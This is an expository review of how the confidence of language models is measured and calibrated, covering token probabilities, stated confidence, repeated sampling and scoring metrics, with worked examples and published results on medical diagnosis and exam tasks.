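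The method needs software that reveals token probabilities. Open-weight models allow this, but many commercial services don't. On OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message saying that reasoning models don't support the feature. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, the poster obtained the probabilities with reasoning switched off, but lost them when restricting the output to a fixed format, as one would for a diagnostic label. On Google's forum, J_Kvt reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash no longer returned them, although Gemini 2.5 Flash had. These are users' reports about models that have since been superseded, but they help explain why so many token-probability studies use small open models.

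The same answer can also have very different token probabilities after different prompts. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept five open models' answers to four sets of general questions fixed and changed only the preceding text. The answers' average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a guess and a probability. In eight of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change reversed whether token probability or stated confidence looked better calibrated. Most of these answers were free text, which a model can phrase in many ways, so the effect may be smaller for a plain yes or no.

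Another failure comes from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found that many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one answer, whether it was right or wrong. They call this polarisation and distinguish it from overconfidence. Overconfident figures can be corrected afterwards if, for example, a model gives 95% to answers that are right 80% of the time and 85% to answers that are right 60% of the time. If it gives 99.9% to every answer, correction can't help because the figures don't distinguish more reliable answers from less reliable ones. Reasoning models differed by developer: gpt-oss and Magistral showed the same polarisation, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept more of the probability spread across the options.

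### Restricting the output to a few labels

Software can force a model to choose between permitted labels by discarding every other token and rescaling the rest to add up to 1. The confidence in "yes" then becomes

P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to "yes", 0.10 to "no" and 0.60 to words such as "possibly" and "unclear". Restricting the answers to "yes" and "no" raises the probability of "yes" to 0.75. "Yes" is still three times as probable as "no", but the result no longer reflects the 0.60 on hedging words.

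Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026), in *The Silent Vote*, blame this rescaling for much of the overconfidence in restricted answers. Their correction starts from the 50 most probable tokens before the restriction. It compares each token v with each label l through their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, and gives the pair a weight of

w(v, l) = max(0, similarity(v, l) − 0.8)

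For each label, every token's probability is then multiplied by the token's weight and the results are summed. The totals are rescaled to add up to 1. If a model splits its probability between "thrilling" and "happy", both words can therefore count toward the label "joy".

They tested the correction on Qwen-3-1.7B and Phi-4-mini, using Reddit comments sorted by emotion and online comments whose toxicity was ambiguous. For Qwen, the expected calibration error (roughly, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) fell from 0.574 to 0.069 on the emotion task and from 0.482 to 0.108 on the toxicity task. The corrected scores also separated right answers from wrong ones slightly to moderately better in all four tests.

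These are large improvements, but both models are small and neither task is medical. The corrected totals still add up to 1 across the labels, so the method still discards any word that resembles neither label. If all the hedging words in the example were like this, "yes" would stay at 0.75. The method may also work poorly for yes and no, because words with opposite meanings appear in similar contexts and can have similar embeddings. Some of the probability that belongs to each label could then be counted toward the other.

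Rescaling can also improve calibration. In the example, 0.75 is the better figure if such answers are right three times in four. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, calculated calibration error with and without rescaling for 125 combinations of small model, test and prompt. The two errors differed by 0.149 on average, or by 0.114 when they used one consistent rule to identify the model's answer. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B's error was 0.891 without rescaling and 0.066 with it. Rescaling hardly matters when the labels already hold nearly all the probability. In Liu and colleagues' diabetes test, the two labels held at least 98%, so rescaling could raise a confidence of 0.60 only to about 0.61.

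### Confidence in the model's own words

The easiest method is to ask the model for a numerical confidence rating along with its answer, which works with any product that returns text. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, put the cost at about 1.7 times that of asking for the label alone.

It is less clear what the stated confidence estimates. The model generates the number as text, and it need not match the probabilities that produced the answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the answer's token probabilities explained only 4.9% of the variation in stated confidence. The stated number could still reflect other information inside the model, but the two measures aren't interchangeable.

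The confidence figures that models state cluster on a few round numbers. When Merdjanovska and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to classify film reviews as positive or negative, it used eight different confidence values, and more than half of its answers were given exactly 95%. With so few values, there are few possible cut-offs for setting aside low-confidence answers. Setting aside the least confident 23.6% left the rest 97.9% accurate, but the next possible cut-off set aside 39.7%. The researchers got a finer scale by weighting each possible digit by its token probability, but many commercial services don't provide these probabilities.

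Stated confidence also tends to be too high. In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) found that the small model Llama 3.2 3B stated an average confidence of 90% on yes-or-no questions about general knowledge but was right 78% of the time. The gap can be much larger on hard questions. The five main models that Karmakar and Chatterjee tested answered between 16% and 29% of a ten-option exam correctly, and their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy.

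A model asked for its confidence sometimes gives no usable number. With one wording of the question, Mistral-7B gave a readable figure in only 0.2% of its replies on a sentiment test. A study that drops unreadable replies may therefore measure calibration on an unrepresentative sample.

### Agreement among repeated answers

With repeated sampling, confidence is the share of runs that give the most common answer. If nine of ten runs return "yes", confidence is 90%. The method works without access to token probabilities, but ten runs take about ten times as much compute as one.

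If the model replies with a single word, agreement between runs is only a rough estimate of the token probability, because each run is a random draw. The temperature also distorts this estimate. A temperature of 0.5 turns an 80% probability of "yes" into 94%, so ten runs would all return "yes" about 55% of the time, giving the label a confidence of 100%.

Sampling can add more when the model reasons before it answers, because different runs may follow different lines of reasoning, whereas the token probability at the end of one run reflects only that run's reasoning. This may explain why two results seem to conflict, though the tasks and models also differed. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, drew ten answers without reasoning at a temperature of 0.5 and found that agreement was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong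 ones. Müller and colleagues drew ten long, reasoned answers to each science and mathematics question and found that agreement was the best calibrated of their four methods.

Measuring confidence by agreement gives 100% to a self-consistent error, a wrong answer that the model repeats in every run. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement with the model's stated confidence and with the probability it gives to "True" when asked about its own answer. On 50 hard science questions put to GPT-4.1 mini, none of the three signals was reliable enough to use alone to decide when the model should abstain.

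### Three ways to score confidence

To score a set of confidence figures, researchers need to know only the figure for each answer and whether that answer was right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. With n_b answers in bin b and N in total,

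ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

A model can get a perfect ECE of 0 by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, but a doctor could not use those identical scores to decide which answers to check. ECE also depends on where the bins begin and end.

The Brier score avoids bins by averaging the squared error of each figure. If p_i is the confidence in answer i, and y_i is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then

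Brier score = (1/N) × Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

In the Brier score, a right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum of squared errors, and a wrong one adds 0.81. Lower scores are better, and the expected score is lowest when the confidence equals the true chance of being right. However, a single Brier score doesn't show whether a poor result comes from bad calibration or from an inability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

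AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5. The area under the curve in the tuberculosis and diabetes studies is the same statistic, but there it compares ill people with healthy people.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Suppose a model gives 99% confidence to each of its 60 right answers and 98% to each of its 40 wrong ones. Every right answer scores above every wrong one, so AUROC is 1, yet average confidence is 98.6% and accuracy is 60%. With ten equal-width bins, all the answers fall into the top bin and ECE is 0.386. A doctor who believed the scores would check almost nothing, although checking every answer scored below 98.5% would catch all the errors.

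Cook and Song's comparison shows a milder version of this. The table gives averages for nine open models on five general text tasks, and accuracy was about 72% for every method.

| Source of confidence | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the label | 0.764 | 0.223 | 0.232 |
| Stated percentage, after the answer | 0.658 | 0.212 | 0.231 |
| Stated on a five-point verbal scale, after the answer | 0.636 | 0.150 | 0.202 |
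| Agreement among ten samples | 0.569 | 0.254 | 0.255 |

Token probability ranked the answers best, but the verbal scale, from "not at all" to "completely" confident, had the lowest calibration error. That error may be low partly because Cook and Song counted "very confident" as 80%, which was close to the models' actual accuracy.

### One hundred diagnoses

Suppose a model labels 100 patients and gives each label a confidence figure.

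| Label | Patients | Confidence | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60 | 90% | 36 | 60% | +30 points |
| No | 40 | 80% | 36 | 90% | −10 points |
| Both | 100 | 86% | 72 | 72% | +14 points |

With each label in its own bin, ECE is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.22. Average confidence exceeds average accuracy by only 0.14, because underconfidence on the "no" labels offsets part of the overconfidence on the "yes" labels. ECE would also be 0.14 if one bin held all 100 answers.

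Neither total shows that the "yes" labels are overconfident by 30 points and the "no" labels underconfident by 10, so each label needs its own score. Narrower bins don't always help. If a model gave 80% confidence to 50 "yes" labels, of which 30 were right, and to 50 "no" labels, all of them right, its pooled accuracy would be 80% and its ECE zero, even though the "yes" labels were overconfident by 20 points. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* uses the term "confidence calibration" for this kind of test, which considers only the probability of the answer the model chose.

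In the 100-patient example, AUROC is 0.32, which is worse than random. Wrong answers mostly have 90% confidence because most of them are "yes" labels, while half of the right answers have only 80%. A doctor who checked the least confident answers first would start with the "no" labels, which are right most often.

The Brier score here is 0.238. In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) split the Brier score into three parts: reliability, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy; resolution, how much accuracy varies between confidence levels; and uncertainty, which depends only on overall accuracy. The score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, in this case 0.058 − 0.022 + 0.202. Tang and Chen read the resolution of one medical image model as evidence that it ordered cases usefully. But resolution is also positive when more confident answers are less accurate, as they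 are here, so it needs to be reported with an AUROC.

### Confidence in the answer and the probability of disease

Tang and Chen also stress that confidence in a decision differs from the probability that a disease is present. The two are equal for a "yes" label, but 80% confidence in a "no" label means a 20% probability that the patient is ill. A written reply such as "No, 20%" is ambiguous because 20% could be the model's confidence in its answer or the probability of disease. A prompt that asks directly for the probability of disease avoids this ambiguity.

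In these terms, the model gives 60 patients a 90% probability of disease, and 60% of them are ill. It gives the other 40 a 20% probability, and 10% of them are ill. Both probabilities are too high, so the model has a single tendency to overestimate disease, which appeared earlier as overconfidence in one label and underconfidence in the other. Its probabilities imply 62 ill patients, but there are only 40.

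The AUROC also depends on which two groups are compared. A random ill patient has a 75% chance of getting a higher probability of disease than a random healthy one, which is an AUROC of 0.75. For correct versus incorrect answers, the AUROC was 0.32. The same output is therefore moderately good at picking out ill patients but misleading about which diagnoses to double-check, because wrong answers tend to get higher confidence than correct ones. If a study reports an AUROC without naming the two groups, readers can't tell which of these it measured.

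The accuracy of the "yes" labels is their PPV, so calibration also depends on how common the disease is. In the example, 40% of the patients are ill, and the model labels 90% of the ill patients "yes" and 60% of the healthy ones "no". If only 10% were ill and those rates stayed the same, the PPV would fall from 60% to 20%. If the model's confidence stayed at 90%, its "yes" labels would then be overconfident by 70 percentage points instead of 30.

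## What calibration tests on medical tasks have found

Most calibration tests in medicine use exam questions, each with one agreed answer. A few test models on whether real patients have a particular disease, and these are the most relevant to false positives.

### Sepsis, arrhythmia and heart failure in 660 patients

*Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 660 patients at a large American medical center. Physicians had reviewed the charts and found sepsis in 43% of the patients, an arrhythmia in 16% and congestive heart failure in 11%. The researchers turned each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into a paragraph of text and gave it to two open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama 3 70B, both since replaced.

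They obtained a probability of disease in two ways. For the token probability, they asked the model whether the patient had the disease, offered A for yes and B for no, and compared its scores for the two letters. For the stated probability, they asked the model how likely the disease was and took the percentage it wrote.

Neither the token probability nor the stated probability distinguished ill patients from healthy ones. Their AUROCs averaged 0.499 and 0.509, about the same as guessing. A conventional classifier trained on the same measurements did better on all three diseases, even arrhythmia, which was hard to detect because the listed measurements include neither a heart rate nor a heart tracing. A classifier trained on Mistral's internal states reached an AUROC of 0.71 for sepsis, so the model contained useful information that its answers didn't reflect.

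The expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the predicted and actual rates, varied much more:

| Source of the probability | Sepsis | Arrhythmia | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional classifier | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Mistral, token probability | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Llama, token probability | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Mistral, stated | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Llama, stated | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
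| Mistral, stated, with the patient's sex in the record | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Llama, stated, with the patient's sex in the record | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Both models beat the trained classifier on sepsis with their token probabilities, which is misleading. Every token probability lay between 0.323 and 0.337, whoever the patient was. The calibration error was therefore little more than the distance between one third and the share of patients who were ill, which is small for sepsis and larger for the two rarer diseases. (Figures this close to one third may partly reflect how the researchers computed the scores.)

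Llama's stated probabilities for heart failure were too high by a much larger margin. Only 11% of the patients had it, so if the stated probabilities were consistently too high, an error of 0.77 means they averaged about 88%. With a cut-off of 50%, none of the 660 patients would have been diagnosed with heart failure based on the letters, but most would have been based on the percentages.

Adding the patient's sex to the record cut that error to 0.01, which puts the average stated probability within one percentage point of 11%. Adding race or ethnicity had nearly the same effect. A patient's sex could not justify such a large drop, and Mistral's figure for heart failure hardly changed. Gao and colleagues don't explain the drop, which may come from a fault in reading the replies. Even if the drop is real, giving every patient a probability of 11% would produce an equally low error.

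The published template describes every patient as "getting worse", which may have pushed the probabilities up. The study has no comparison without those words.

### Why next-word probability is not pre-test probability

A pre-test probability is a doctor's estimate of the chance of disease before test results arrive. It starts from how common the disease is among similar patients. A language model is trained to predict text, so the probability it gives "yes" after a case description reflects how often such a text would continue with "yes". This probability would match the doctor's estimate only if the training texts described patients in the proportions that hospitals see. That seems unlikely, because people mostly write up cases in which something was wrong.

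Gao and colleagues argue that estimating risk requires knowledge of real patients and of prevalence, which language models often lack. The conventional classifier got that knowledge from training on patients from the same hospital, but a language model has no comparable source unless the prompt supplies one.

### A scan mentioned but never shown

*Prompts Without Evidence* (Vu and Balloccu, 2026) comes closest to measuring how wording changes a model's confidence in a diagnosis. Its data came from a German study of 701 people with current major depression and 1,071 healthy controls. Open models that read text and images received each person's clinical data as text and classified the person as depressed or a control. In a second condition, the prompt also mentioned that MRI data were available, but the models received no scan.

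The table shows the two small models that changed most. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and higher is better.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, F1 | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, ECE | Ministral-3-3B, F1 | Ministral-3-3B, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical data only | 0.15 | 0.376 | 0.06 | 0.361 |
| With a mention of MRI data | 0.73 | 0.164 | 0.48 | 0.199 |
| With a false mention of functional MRI | 0.70 | — | 0.36 | — |
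| With a remark about the weather | 0.06 | — | 0.03 | — |

Mentioning a scan raised the models' predicted probability of depression for both patients and controls, as a threshold shift would. Calibration still improved, probably because both models' initial probabilities were far too low. A model that called everyone healthy with complete certainty would have an ECE of 0.396 on this group, close to both models' initial ECEs. Any phrase that pushed them toward "depression" would have helped, but the same push could do harm in a clinic where few people are depressed.

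Calling everyone depressed would give an F1 of 0.57. Qwen's 0.73 shows that its answers drew on the clinical data, so a threshold shift doesn't fully explain its result. Qwen had this data from the start but used it only after the prompt included a sentence that added no information.

Larger models changed little. On a second dataset, about cognitive decline, mentioning MRI worsened the performance of several models that had been doing well without it.

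### Alzheimer's disease or depression

At least one test has found a model to be underconfident. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) created 45 short artificial cases of cognitive impairment and presented each in three formats. Models had to choose between Alzheimer-type disease and depression and give a confidence figure. OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano was right in 93.5% of the 108 answers that had a correct label, but its average confidence was 78.4%, about 15 points lower.

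The exception was cases with moderate evidence for Alzheimer's disease and some conflicting signs of depression. The model got four of nine answers right on these cases, with 73% confidence. The nine answers come from only three cases, so the size of the failure is uncertain. Still, the model's confidence fell by about five points when information was missing and didn't fall at all when the evidence conflicted, which suggests a real weakness.

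All seven of the model's errors were Alzheimer's cases that it called depression. The published averages also allow a rough estimate of its confidence in each label:

| Label given | Answers | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer-type disease | 47 | 100% | about 80% |
| Depression | 61 | 89% | about 77% |

In this test, the model was underconfident on both labels, and more so on Alzheimer's disease, which it also tended not to diagnose.

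The format had modest effects. Listing depression first roughly halved the odds of an Alzheimer's answer, and identifying the options by name instead of by letter lowered confidence by about three points.

GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model, got all 108 answers right with an average confidence of 79%. The gap may be reasonable, because Nazzal deliberately wrote some cases with moderate or incomplete evidence, and a careful doctor would be less than certain about those even if the intended answer was always likelier.

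### Examination questions

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Charité hospital in Berlin, tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence in that answer from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
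|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

These errors are small, and the true ones are probably smaller. The researchers calculated ECE within each specialty and then averaged the results. With 100 questions, a perfectly calibrated model that is right 90% of the time would have an ECE of roughly 0.02 to 0.04 by chance.

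Averaged over the models, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Comparing the best and worst of 20 small samples exaggerates the difference. Boie and colleagues also note that they didn't control for how hard the questions were. Their prompt may also have confused some models, because it asked them to "rate the uncertainty" of an answer on a scale where 100 meant certain.

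Older models did much worse. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 655 licensing questions, each in its original form and two rephrasings. Seven models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, were overconfident by 18 to 34 points. Four were underconfident by 3 to 11 points, including the two most accurate, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

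The 12 models were barely more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Their confidence averaged 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones, and no model had a gap of more than six points. Even Qwen2-72B, whose average confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly, at 58%, was only two points more confident when right than when wrong.

Medical training didn't help in this comparison. Llama OpenBio, a medical model with 70 billion parameters, was less accurate than the general Llama-3-70B (59% against 63%) and far more confident (78% against 57%). *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), a study of questions about patients' records, found that MedGemma-27B was about as accurate as the general Gemma 3 27B but worse calibrated. Its largest gap between confidence and accuracy at any confidence level was 0.71, against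 0.28 for Gemma 3. Several of the most accurate models in the Finnish study were mildly underconfident, though finding a fact in a record is easier than making a diagnosis.

### Warnings about incomplete information

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning in the prompt would lower models' confidence. They gave five models 500 examination questions with no warning and with each of three warnings of increasing strength. The mildest was "Some clinical details may be incomplete." The strongest said the information might not be enough for a definite diagnosis and asked for a cautious answer if the model was unsure. The table compares no warning with the strongest one.

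| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Wrong with at least 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% → 84% | 81% → 80% | 3.4% → 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78% → 80% | 91% → 90% | 18.0% → 13.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% → 68% | 90% → 86% | 24.8% → 16.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% → 75% | 91% → 90% | 22.2% → 21.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% → 50% | 99% → 97% | 49.8% → 49.2% |

The warnings in Tahermazandarani and colleagues' study described a problem that the questions didn't have. The clinical details were the same as before and accuracy barely changed, so a well-calibrated model would not have become less confident. This weakens their conclusion that models fail to take in the warnings. GPT-5, which was slightly underconfident throughout, responded about as it should have.

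The overconfident models had reason to lower their confidence figures, and two of them did so enough to substantially reduce their confident errors. These errors fell by more than a quarter for GPT-4o and by a third for GPT-4o mini, although average confidence fell by only one and four points, respectively. Part of the drop in errors may come from confidence figures that moved just below the 80% cut-off.

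### Questions without a right answer

The same researchers then replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option 38% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%. But GPT-5's average confidence fell from 81% to 69%. Only 19% of its answers were both wrong and given with at least 80% confidence, compared with 43% for GPT-4o and 76% for Mistral. (The figures for Llama 3 are inconsistent, since they show more high-confidence errors than total errors.) GPT-5's confidence was therefore a better indicator of possible errors than the other two models' was.

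The new option wasn't quite true, because the question still gave enough information and the right answer was missing from the choices. This makes the low rates of abstention harder to interpret, since a model that knew the answer might reasonably have picked the closest remaining option.

In September 2026, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on 1,373 exam questions, each with "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer" among the options. "I don't know or cannot answer" was correct for 162 questions, and 100 of the questions concerned an organ that doesn't exist. GPT-6 Sol chose the correct option for only 8.6% of the 162.

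These questions explain most of the model's apparent overconfidence on the set. Its average confidence was 97.3% and its accuracy was 82.7%, a gap of almost 15 points. But its accuracy was 94.6% on the 1,096 questions with a correct medical answer. The reported rates imply that about 148 of its 237 errors came from the 162 unanswerable questions. If it was about equally confident on both kinds, it was overconfident by only about three points on ordinary examination questions.

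The prompt didn't warn the model that some questions had no answer. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite an earlier test in which such a warning raised GPT-4o's recognition of unanswerable questions from 4% to about 50%.

### Difficult diagnostic cases

The same study included 915 difficult cases from medical journals, each with four possible diagnoses, and 34 case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with six. It also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns only probabilities for the options it receives. AUROC here compares right answers with wrong ones.

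| Test | GPT-6 Sol: accuracy | Confidence | AUROC | Jev: accuracy | Confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examination questions | 82.7% | 97.3% | 0.801 | 74.8% | 81.1% | 0.845 |
| Research questions | 78.2% | 92.3% | 0.732 | 78.4% | 92.0% | 0.766 |
| Difficult cases | 82.4% | 90.8% | 0.768 | 59.8% | 69.9% | 0.645 |
| Journal challenges | 82.4% | 94.4% | — | 61.8% | 67.6% | — |

GPT-6 Sol was overconfident on every set, but least on the difficult cases, where the gap was 8.4 points. Its confidence on those cases was also somewhat useful for finding errors. It gave at least 90% confidence to 71% of the difficult cases and got 91% of those right. The figures imply that it got only about 61% of the rest right. A doctor who checked only that remaining 29% would catch about 64% of the errors.

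Every patient in these cases had one of the listed diseases, so the test doesn't measure false diagnoses in healthy people. The cases and their answers were also published before the models were released, so the models' training data may have included them.

Image-reading models may do worse when they have to come up with the diagnoses themselves. *DDX-TRACE* (2026) asked such models to list possible diagnoses with probabilities. Several assigned substantial probability to clinically unacceptable diagnoses, even when their list also included a plausible one. Performance was about the same for common and rarer conditions, which is some evidence that unfamiliar diseases aren't harder for the models.

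### The case that confidence is already usable

Cook and Song argue that language models are already "confidence-aware" classifiers when researchers read the token probabilities of the labels. Their best single combination, Qwen 3.5 9B with one way of scoring labels, reached an AUROC of 0.793 and an ECE of only 0.053 on general text tasks. They suggest that uncertainty on these tasks comes mostly from ambiguous texts, whereas on question-answering tasks it comes from gaps in knowledge.

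If that distinction is right, their result may not apply to diagnosis, which involves both kinds of uncertainty. Jev's results allow a rough check, because both studies used version 1.13. Its confidence distinguished right from wrong answers less well on difficult diagnostic cases (AUROC 0.645) than on Cook and Song's text tasks (0.801) or medical examination questions (0.845). Even when it gave at least 90% confidence on the difficult cases, it was wrong about one time in four.

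In Gao and colleagues' test, the token probabilities carried no information about who was ill. This is a stronger counterexample, but it comes from much older models, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with the newer models and scoring methods.

### Images and radiology reports

In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, on questions about medical images. They measured confidence by agreement among 20 samples and found that all eight models were overconfident, by 19 to 34 points. Size made little difference, as the smallest and largest Qwen3-VL models were both overconfident by 30 points.

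The gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller for closed questions, such as yes-or-no questions, than for open ones. For stated confidence, the mid-sized models had an average ECE of 0.243 on closed questions and 0.419 on open ones. Some of this difference is arithmetic, since a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions is right half the time and can be overconfident by at most 50 points. Stated confidence also ranked closed answers poorly, with an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.60 for the mid-sized models. Byun and colleagues cut the average ECE for closed questions from 0.243 to 0.038 by correcting the confidence scores afterwards, but AUROC did not change because the usual correction keeps the answers in the same order.

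Small models trained for a single task can be better calibrated. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), models judged whether radiology reports contained an inconsistency. Most of the small trained models had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.03, while Gemma and Llama showed large gaps between the predicted probability of an inconsistency and the actual frequency when their predictions were close to 0 or 1.

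In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) generated 2,000 questions that patients might ask a chatbot about 200 radiology reports. They collected 12,000 answers from GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each with a confidence score from 1 to 10. Another model graded the answers, and radiologists checked a sample. Confidence scores clustered near the top of the scale, with 69% of Grok 4's answers scored 10 and 84% of GPT-4o mini's scored 9.

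Serious errors received a score of 8 or higher in 129 of 146 cases (88%), but so did nearly all answers, right or wrong. For Claude, the reported rates imply that about 97% of all answers scored at least 8, compared with 16 of its 26 serious errors (62%). A Claude answer that scored below 8 was therefore roughly ten times as likely as its average answer to contain a serious error. Low scores were useful in this way even though the overall correlation between score and accuracy was at most 0.124 for any model. But a patient who trusted every answer with a score of 8 or higher would have missed most of the serious errors.

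Half of the answers came from prompts that also gave the patient's age, sex, race and insurance. These details raised the odds of an inadequate answer by about 11%, an effect barely distinguishable from chance. In one case, a model told an 87-year-old about a rib fracture that the report didn't confirm, and mentioned the patient's age as a reason. Shin and colleagues don't report whether the models' confidence rose with the added details.

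### Confidence by label and by wording

None of these studies reports calibration separately for positive and negative diagnoses of a disease. Nazzal's published averages allow an estimate, but only for a choice between two illnesses. In the 660-patient study, Llama's stated probabilities for heart failure are an extreme case of overconfident positive labels, while its token probabilities would have produced only negative labels. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho separate the research-question results by true answer. Jev answered correctly on 85% of the "yes" questions, 84% of the "no" questions and 27% of the "maybe" questions. These figures measure how often Jev was right, not how confident it was, and the questions are about published abstracts.

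Three of the studies measure confidence under different wordings. Stated confidence changed by only one to four points with the strongest warning and by about three points with Nazzal's change of format. Label probabilities changed greatly in the small models Vu and Balloccu tested. Omar and colleagues phrased every question three ways but pooled the results.

So there is no direct evidence on whether a leading prompt makes a current model overconfident in its positive diagnoses. Overall overconfidence can't settle the question, because a push toward "yes" should make positive labels overconfident and negative ones underconfident. Suppose a model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, and a phrase that carries no information adds 1 to the log-odds of disease for every patient:

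| True probability of disease | Probability after the phrase | Label | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | No, as before | −13 points |
| 40% | 64% | Yes, formerly no | +24 points |
| 80% | 92% | Yes, as before | +12 points |

The worst errors are in patients whose label the phrase changed, because each has less than a 50% chance of being ill. In a screening population, where most patients resemble the first row, the model would look underconfident on average even though it was overconfident in every positive label. To test for this, researchers need the average confidence and the accuracy of each label under each wording. If they keep the model's individual answers, they could calculate both without running the model again.

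## Why repeated sampling can miss the error

Repeating a prompt to check a doubtful diagnosis only estimates how often the model gives a positive diagnosis for that patient under that prompt. A phrase that pushes the model toward a positive diagnosis does so in every run, so ten positive results may be due to the phrase rather than the patient's record.

### One healthy patient, three wordings

Suppose a model answers yes for a healthy patient with probability 0.97 under one wording of the question, 0.40 under another and 0.25 under a third. Ten samples with the first wording will all be yes about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). A doctor who saw only samples with that wording would usually conclude that the model was sure of the diagnosis, although it would say no more often than yes under either of the other wordings. More samples with the first wording wouldn't help, because they would only bring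 the share of yes answers closer to 97%.

The variance of the answers shows how much uncertainty these samples miss. Count yes as 1 and no as 0. An answer that is yes with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is zero if the answer never changes and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when yes and no are equally likely. If someone picks one of the three wordings at random and samples once, the variance of the answer has two parts:

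total variance = average variance within wordings + variance between wordings

| Wording | Probability of yes | Variance within the wording |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.97 | 0.029 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.240 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.188 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.152 |

The total variance is 0.54 × 0.46, or 0.248. Of this, 0.152 is variance within wordings and 0.096 is variance between them. Sampling only the first wording gives a variance of 0.029, about 12% of the total, while sampling only the second gives 0.240, nearly all of it. In this example, repeated sampling understates the uncertainty most under the wording that steers the model most strongly.

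*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same split to free-text answers, after converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It uses the variation between wordings to measure how much a model responds to a question's phrasing instead of its meaning.

Averaging over the three wordings would lower the model's confidence from 97% to 54%. The answer would still be yes, which is wrong, but a doctor would have good reason to check a diagnosis given at 54%.

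### Wrong answers that survive resampling

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common self-consistent errors are on trivia and science questions. They took the model's answer with randomness off, then drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. A wrong answer counted as self-consistent only if all 16 answers meant the same thing.

In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors, where a model repeats the same error across samples, stayed about the same or rose slightly. Resampling can therefore expose a smaller share of larger models' errors.

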